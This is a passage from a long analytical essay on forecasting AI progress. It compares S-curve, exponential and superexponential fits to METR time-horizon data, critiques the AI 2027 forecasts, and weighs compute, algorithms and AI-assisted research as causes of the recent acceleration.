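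They also built a more complicated model, in which a system's ability is its base ability from ordinary training multiplied by its reasoning ability. Each component follows its own S-curve. In their fit, base ability passed its turning point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and reasoning ability was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Because the model multiplies the two, fast growth in reasoning could hide the levelling off in base ability.

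For this kind of model, Ge and colleagues proved that the product of any number of S-curves with regular, well-separated turning points keeps rising steeply until the last curve reaches its turning point. By then the product is already at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can double at most twice more. A long run of fast growth can therefore end soon after the last source of growth starts to run out.

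The theorem assumes a fixed number of components, but the product keeps growing if developers keep finding new ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that forecasting AI depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, which can be judged only with knowledge of the field. A plateau follows only if reasoning is the last component, which the mathematics can't establish.

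In their comparison, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, while METR's exponential had 340. But they measured the errors in units of time, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. This choice matters a great deal when some horizons are a hundred times as long as others. If a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 7 minutes instead of 3.5, it is off by a factor of two, but the squared error is only about 12. If the curve is 10% off for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 320 minutes, the squared error is 1,024. On a logarithmic scale, the squared error for GPT-4 would be about fifty times as large as the one for Opus 4.5.

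With squared error in raw time, the choice of curve thus depends mostly on the newest models. There is some reason to give them more weight, since a closer fit to GPT-2 would be of little use, but their measurements are also the noisiest in absolute terms. A typical error of half a doubling is about a minute and a half for GPT-4 and more than two hours for Opus 4.5. Minimizing squared error in minutes therefore fits the curve partly to that noise.

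Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because each curve was built to minimize a different kind of error. They also tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them, and their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, which almost always improves the fit to past data. For these reasons, they say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast, only a plausible alternative to show that the exponential forecast is fragile. That aim is reasonable, but the paper's title makes a much stronger claim.

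### What the next models showed

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time." But a release doesn't measure a model's time horizon, and METR didn't publish its first estimate for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, until 20 February. After METR corrected its calculations in March, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

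If horizons were following an S-curve past its turning point, they would grow by fewer hours each month. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than double its horizon, a gain of nearly 7 hours.

The 12-hour figure is less certain than it sounds, however. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons moved by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, at which Opus 4.6 was far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model is unusually good at this kind of work in general, so the high scores probably reflect real ability. But a few tasks can greatly change a measurement near the top of the scale.

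The shape of METR's success curve also affects its horizon estimates. When METR replaced a model's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and stretch it toward longer tasks. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve cut recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

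Even a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes is only weak evidence for an S-curve. It is 1.35 times Opus 4.5's horizon, which amounts to a doubling time of about six months, slower than the headline reading implies but slightly faster than the long-run trend. The interval supports the S-curve better, because its lower end equals Opus 4.5's horizon, so the reading alone doesn't quite rule out that progress had stopped. But the two models attempted the same tasks, so errors in those tasks affect both, and the difference between their horizons is more certain than either horizon.

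Later models made the case much stronger. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours among public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months on a new, longer task set. These results are also a better test of the two-component model, because its forecasts nearly match METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then plateau. Few models have come out since July, but none of the published measurements suggests a plateau.

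The June 2025 turning point was therefore wrong, and the nearby plateau it implied has not appeared. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, the curve would be less than 3% below an exponential that had reached 27 hours, a gap too small to detect with any existing measurement. Ge and colleagues were also right that a good fit to past readings is weak support for a forecast. Their own S-curve fitted the past far better than METR's line by their measure, but its forecast for the next model was wrong. Yet the version of their paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still says that the turning point has passed.

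### Slowdowns that came late, and one that came

Alexander gives that paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame." Second place goes to the solar power forecasts in the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. Year after year, the report showed annual installations staying near the previous year's level or falling a little, but they kept growing. Each forecast was close to a persistence forecast of annual additions. If additions grow by 30% a year, a forecast that holds them constant is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years. The agency describes these projections as scenarios based on governments' policies, not predictions. That is a fair defence of any single projection, but it is less convincing when every revision has to go in the same direction.

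The United Nations' projections of birth rates take third place. In Alexander's chart of countries where the birth rate was falling steadily, one projection after another shows the decline about to slow, while the actual rate keeps falling. The forecasters had good reason to expect a slowdown eventually, since a birth rate can't fall below zero, but that limit is almost no help in predicting whether the decline will end next year or in twenty years. South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off at last, while those of Chile and Colombia are still falling.

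The airspeed record did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody has broken it since 1976. Until then it had kept rising with new kinds of engine, such as jets, which took over when propeller aircraft reached their limit. Alexander attributes the halt to the limits of the last engine type and a lack of commercial or political will to pay for the next. Rocket planes dropped from bombers had already flown about twice as fast, so the record is well below what physics allows.

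A forecaster could have made either mistake with this record. One who correctly calculated the top speed of propeller planes could still have missed the jet, and one who had watched engines replace each other for fifty years could have spent the next half century waiting for another replacement. Ge and colleagues' model describes this kind of history, with one component levelling off as the next takes over. Predicting the end of the trend required knowing that no new engine was coming, and that depended on budgets as much as on aerodynamics.

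Alexander chose the solar and birth-rate examples because forecasters got them wrong, so they can't show how often people predict a slowdown too early. A critic could make a similar list of exponentials that people extended too far. The examples do support his narrower point that people can know a curve must flatten without knowing when. Anyone who predicts a date should say what measurement would prove the prediction wrong.

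### Growth that reaches infinity

Forecasters can also go wrong by expecting too much acceleration. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. In one of its supporting documents, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

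One of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches a threshold. Jurkovic put this threshold at a month and a half and Lifland put it at ten years. Each gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to a superexponential curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In a typical run, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The next doubling takes 4.05 months and the one after that about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

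t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so t never exceeds 45 months. The curve fits an infinite number of doublings into less than four years:

| Months from the start | Steady 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model in 2025. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, so a model with a starting horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

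A curve that is absurd in the long run can still be useful for a year or two, as titotal accepts, but there must be some reason to prefer this particular curve. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, so the public record understates how fast progress is speeding up. But if companies held older models longer before release, correcting for the delay moves those models further back in time than newer ones. This stretches out the record and makes recent growth look slower, which is the opposite of what Lifland and Jurkovic argued.

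Proponents of faster-than-exponential growth pointed to the quick doublings in task length in 2024 and 2025, but a permanent step up to a faster exponential would explain those just as well. They also argued that long tasks may need few skills that medium-length tasks don't already require, so going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. This might be true, but titotal suspects the opposite, because models have far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to learn from, though neither side had measurements.

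Even the curve that the forecast called exponential grew faster than an exponential. The simulation assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and applied this to every curve, so the doubling time shrank in all of them. When titotal ran that assumption backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the boost from AI tools between 2022 and 2024 was 3 to 30%. The forecasters had chosen a sensible figure for the present speed-up but hadn't checked what the formula implied about the past.

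The most important part of the critique for choosing a curve is a pair of fits to METR's data. Both curves accelerated, had three adjustable parameters and matched the data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months at that date. METR's trend had only 11 record-setting models at the time, and titotal thought METR was right to fit only a plain exponential to so few points.

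Lifland and Jurkovic's other method used an S-curve to estimate when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They put that level at a score of 1.5. They set the curve's ceiling at 2.0 themselves instead of fitting it to the data, and reported that moving it between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out at about 0.5, close to the scores AI had already reached.

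Lifland replied that this fit deserved no weight, because the reference solutions to the tasks score 1.0, so higher scores are plainly possible. He was right to put this knowledge ahead of the data, but it only ruled out low ceilings and couldn't justify a ceiling of 2.0. In the end, the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead of the fitted curve.

Lifland, writing also for his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted several of the criticisms. The two paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and dropped the argument about release dates. They agreed that their choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary, but not that acceleration was implausible. Lifland thought the case for acceleration was strongest at very long horizons, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. His updated model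 put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, and still gave a 25 to 40% chance of one arriving by the end of 2027.

The two also challenged their critics to produce a better model. People have to make plans, and a flawed model may be more useful than none. titotal declined to offer one and recommended plans that would work under very different futures. This is good advice for anyone who can follow it, but a government deciding how soon to prepare still has to give some weight to each future. It would need to know that the AI 2027 figures came largely from the forecasters' judgement and only partly from a measured trend.

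### Has growth been faster than exponential?

The best-known graph of the superexponential curve was published with AI 2027, but its line didn't come from the simulation, as titotal discovered and Lifland confirmed. The graph's errors are therefore weak evidence against the superexponential formula. The line was too high, showing an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, managed 25 minutes. A commenter in a discussion started by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the model.

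The formula was quite accurate over the first ten months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a 15-minute horizon grows to 78 minutes over that period, compared with 70 minutes if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, which came out ten months after AI 2027, was a little over an hour. The two curves were still so close that METR's result supports both equally.

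By late 2026 the published AI 2027 scenario was still ahead of the measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares its time horizons with those inferred from the capabilities index for the same models. The ratios imply that the scenario's horizons were about three times as long, which is less than six months of progress at the latest doubling time.

Several findings favour a few separate speed-ups over a doubling time that shrinks smoothly. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola, a curve that also reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI dates a 90% speed-up in growth on its capabilities index to April 2024, and a 40% speed-up in the growth of METR's time horizons to October 2024. After a single speed-up of this kind, growth is exponential again, with a shorter but constant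 doubling time.

The speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 may be another such change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR puts it at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. If so, growth has some of the feedback that a superexponential curve assumes. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check whether the growth rate is still rising or has settled at a higher level.

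Two speed-ups in about two years make a constant doubling time less plausible than it was in 2025. But they don't show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and they don't support any date for the horizon becoming infinite.

### Fitting on early data and scoring on later data

A good fit to past data isn't enough to decide which curve to use. A forecaster can test the options with a hindcast, giving each method only the data up to some past date and scoring its predictions against what came next. Epoch AI compared eight curves this way. A small hindcast is easy to do by hand.

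The forecasts below are made in April 2025, when o3 came out, and predict the best horizon in early February 2026. On METR's enlarged task set, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. The seven-month and 4.5-month doubling times had both been published by then. (AI 2027 used the 4.5-month doubling time for 80% horizons, but here it applies to the 50% horizon.) Errors are measured in doublings, so being too high or too low by a factor of two counts the same. The forecasts are compared with Opus 4.6's horizon, measured once on all of METR's tasks and once on only the private ones.

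| Method | Forecast | Error against 12 hours | Error against 7.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.0 hours | 2.6 too low | 1.8 too low |
| S-curve at its turning point in April 2025 | 2.9 hours | 2.0 too low | 1.3 too low |
| Doubling every 7 months | 5.3 hours | 1.2 too low | 0.4 too low |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 9.0 hours | 0.4 too low | 0.3 too high |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each one 10% shorter | 9.9 hours | 0.3 too low | 0.5 too high |

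Persistence and the S-curve do worst whichever outcome is used. The accelerating curve does best when all of METR's tasks are counted, but the steady 4.5-month doubling does best when only the private tasks are. One later measurement was enough to show that the S-curve put the plateau in the wrong year, but not whether growth was exponential or faster.

The forecaster should therefore repeat the test from many starting dates, choose the candidate curves before looking at the outcomes, and keep the curves simple. When METR tested different ways of estimating a horizon on groups of tasks left out of the fit, the most accurate method was a simpler one that gave every model the same slope. Giving each model its own slope fitted the known results more closely but predicted the left-out results less well, because it also fitted the noise.

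Hindcasts favour whichever curve fit the recent past, and they can't reveal a ceiling that growth has not yet approached. So a forecast should report several curves even if one of them performs best in hindcasts. The next table starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon in METR's November 2026 update. The 100-hour ceiling is only an illustration.

| Method | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
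|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, starting from the latest growth path | 54 hours | 79 hours | 97 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 49 hours | 89 hours | 291 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 86 hours | 272 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| First doubling in 3.6 months, each one 10% shorter | 90 hours | 389 hours | about 37,000 hours |

In May 2027, a reading near 50 hours would fit either the S-curve or a return to the old seven-month trend, and a reading near 90 hours would fit either a steady exponential or an accelerating one. After a full year, the S-curve and seven-month forecasts would differ by only about 12%. A forecaster who has to make a decision before 2028 can't wait for readings to settle which curve is right, and has to weight each curve based on what is driving the growth and whether it can continue.

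## Finding the causes that could change the trend

A trend can stay steady while its causes change. If developers add computing power more slowly but find better training methods faster, time horizons may keep doubling on schedule, and a forecaster who looks only at the trend won't see that it now depends more on training methods. To foresee a break before it shows up in the data, the forecaster has to list the inputs to AI progress and ask how long each can keep growing.

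### The inputs and their limits

The main inputs to AI progress are computing power (compute), the money to pay for it, the energy to run it, the data that models learn from, the algorithms that turn compute and data into ability, and the research labour to find better algorithms.

Some of these, such as money, have limits that a forecaster can estimate. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 covered by Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Three more years at that rate would multiply revenue by 512. These companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would then take in a large part of the world's income. Revenue growth therefore has to slow within a few years, whatever happens to the models.

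The limits on data and energy are less strict. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, but developers can also train on model-generated text and on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) found that electric power was the tightest of four limits on the largest training runs, but concluded that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably still be possible by 2030.

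### What happens when one input slows

Researchers often multiply training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the result effective compute. If compute grows c-fold a year and efficiency grows a-fold, effective compute grows c × a-fold. Now suppose that the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute. Its doubling time is then

d = constant / (log c + log a)

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, while the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure. If compute growth falls to twofold a year and efficiency keeps growing threefold, the doubling time lengthens by a factor of log 12 / log 6, to 5.0 months.

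But algorithms probably wouldn't keep improving as before, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in compute, the doubling time goes to 7.2 months. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours:

| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms unaffected: doubling time | Horizon after 2 years | Algorithms slow in proportion: doubling time | Horizon after 2 years |
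|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3.6 months | 2,700 hours | 3.6 months | 2,700 hours |
| Twofold | 5.0 months | 760 hours | 7.2 months | 270 hours |
| None | 8.1 months | 210 hours | No growth | 27 hours |

Someone watching only the time horizon would notice the milder slowdown late. After six months, the horizon would be 62 hours instead of 86. That gap is slightly less than half a doubling, about the size of an ordinary measurement error. Watching chip sales could have revealed the slowdown earlier, since companies have to buy and install chips before they can train models on them.

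Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue for the right-hand side of the table in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If algorithmic progress also comes from spending on compute, as they assume, then growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they forecast that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Their model assumes that AI will not speed up the research.

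Growth in compute has already slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, so the number of doublings a year has halved from 2.6 to 1.3. If the growth rate of time horizons were strictly proportional to that of compute, it should eventually halve too, but time horizons have grown faster since 2024.

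This counts against the proportional model but doesn't refute it. Chips take time to install, the figure covers the whole world, not just frontier companies, and a company can shift compute from serving customers to research. All of these could delay the effect of a slowdown without preventing it. Alternatively, compute may have contributed less to recent growth than the model assumes.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, favours this second explanation, writing in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵.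 If both numbers are right, some of the best models of 2026 used less than five times the training compute of the best model three years earlier. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thought that more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the recent acceleration.

If algorithms supply four-fifths of the growth in effective compute, halving the growth rate of training compute lengthens effective compute's doubling time only from 3.6 to 4.0 months. But Kaplan is not saying that compute no longer matters.

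Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress even if no final training run needed more of them.

Outsiders can follow one component of AI progress separately by tracking pretraining loss, the subject of Kaplan's article. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their loss curves, but a forecaster who relied only on these curves would miss what reinforcement learning has added.

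### Deliberate delays

Developers can also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive argued for this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer. On 30 November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the announcement, also describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

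The AI Futures Project expects the six weeks to set progress back by far less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model understates the delay slightly. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses little of what drives its progress. If progress did slip by the full six weeks, that would be 0.38 of a doubling at the latest rate, and time horizons would be about 23% shorter on any given date. Even if the setback is small, the next model may come out late, and someone who tests for a break then could mistake one postponed release for a slowdown.

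The 14-day wait matters more because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic always kept to it, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation.

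### Reasoning models and the doubts about scaling

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. By that autumn, many people thought this had stopped working. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in November that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, two months earlier. It trained o1 by having the model work through problems at length and using reinforcement learning to favour the reasoning that succeeded. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while o1 solved 74%. Scores rose steadily with the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning, and also with the amount used to think about each question. Developers therefore had two new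 ways to turn compute into ability when the old one seemed to be reaching its limits.

Even if the sceptics were right about pretraining, they may have been wrong about AI progress overall because they based their forecast on that one input. Epoch AI's curve comparison found that reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

Part of that speed was probably temporary. Suppose a company starts by using 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and raises that amount tenfold a year, while its total training compute grows 2.5-fold. Reinforcement learning's share quadruples every year and reaches 100% after about 3.3 years. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total. *METR time horizons* used this reasoning to predict that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a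 sizeable part of compute spending. METR's November measurements show no slowdown yet, but the predicted period has another year left.

A forecaster could estimate the chance that another such method will arrive in time by counting past arrivals and treating them as random events with a constant rate. If only reasoning models count, there has been one in the six years since 2020, and the chance of another within two years is 28%. Adding the training on human feedback that produced ChatGPT makes two and raises the chance to 49%. A looser definition that admits four raises it to 74%. The estimate depends almost entirely on what the forecaster counts as a new method. The rate may also not be constant, because the number of people and machines searching for new methods has grown enormously since 2020.

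Anyone who extends the overall trend is making an assumption about where future progress will come from. METR's long-run trend, with its seven-month doubling time, covers years with and without new methods, so extending it means assuming roughly the same mix. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from the period just after a major new method. Extending that rate for several years means assuming either that reasoning can still improve a lot or that something equally good will replace it.

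### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Research labour is the input that could change most abruptly, because AI can now do some of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

METR published the best outside evidence on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic invited the researchers in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the design. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal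 data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

AI progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's overall judgement, which draws on more than the index, is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

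When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

Mowshowitz points out that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change in the rate of progress. Including the unreleased internal models makes the slope itself steeper.

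METR then guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the 80%, the most important number in the assessment, because the evidence that Anthropic redacted included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the details of possible bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable motive.

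### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms instead start at two units and training compute at one, doubling the total from three to six requires algorithms to contribute five, a 2.5-fold increase.

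Better algorithms in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. In the simplest model, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. With experimental compute unchanged, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about how much progress speeds up and gets a range of four to nine times as much labour. She then raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

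Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was of the same quality and no wordier, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though colleagues at METR dispute his assumptions. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely. These estimates cover different months and partly different things, but the range from twofold to twelvefold shows that nobody has measured this input well.

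### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, defined as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. The most aggressive forecaster among them had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

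From METR's two figures, they estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Eighty per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They then reach a date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the judgement of which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
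| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

According to Lifland and colleagues, the 1.7 figure puts the real speed-up about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Measured time horizons were still behind the scenario, so it was not consistently too fast or too slow.

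The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since several use data from the same company over the same few months. Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, since most of those who revised their dates were reacting to one heavily redacted report. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, now suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists others who revised their dates in November.

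The 1.7 is also sensitive to two guesses, the overall speed-up and AI's share of it. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be 1.3. With a threefold speed-up, the high end of METR's range, it would be 2.4. At the low end, with an overall speed-up of 1.3 and half of it due to AI, it would be 1.14. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so the low-end figure would leave nothing to explain.

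February 2027 is the least reliable date in the table. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up assumes that the model is right and the world happened to follow one of its fastest paths, but the model may be wrong. Suppose someone initially gave the model an 80% chance of being right, and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing such a speed-up, they should give the model only about a 35% chance of being right. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

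### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival cause in comments on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The acceleration of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, which improved about twice as fast once the company introduced reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same factor. That acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

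This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because a company that is catching up accelerates more than the frontier does. It is also consistent with the unreleased models, which rule out a single jump followed by the old rate, but not the lasting change of slope that nostalgebraist proposes. However, METR's judgement about AI's role counts against it, and METR formed that judgement with access to evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't seen.

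If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate and eventually slow as that method matures. If AI research assistance caused it, better models should speed up research further, and the rate should keep rising. Another year of index scores would help distinguish between these explanations, provided that the benchmarks have hard questions left.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that much of the acceleration came from the compute researchers use for experiments. When a company's researchers suddenly get more done, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, compute is credited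 with 45% of the gain. Tadepalli's full calculation attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this, because the compute used in a final training run is separate from the compute spent on experiments. But Tadepalli only infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. If the inference is right, AI's contribution depends on a chip supply that is now growing more slowly, and the speed-up will be easier to stop than the AI Futures Project expects.

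Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will then explode. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. The first step now looks much stronger to him, but the second is less certain. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in compute contradicts economists who thought a shortage of compute would block any gain from extra labour, but the shortage could still limit gains later.

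The inputs may also depend on each other in ways that simple formulas leave out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If many methods are like this, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from growing compute and would disappear if compute stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would show it.

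### Bio Anchors and the cost of one wrong input

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from its inputs is Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy using 2020 algorithms. She based her estimates on several biological comparisons, ranging from the computation a human brain performs before adulthood to the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute required, how fast chips would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. In her projection, developers could afford the required compute by around 2050.

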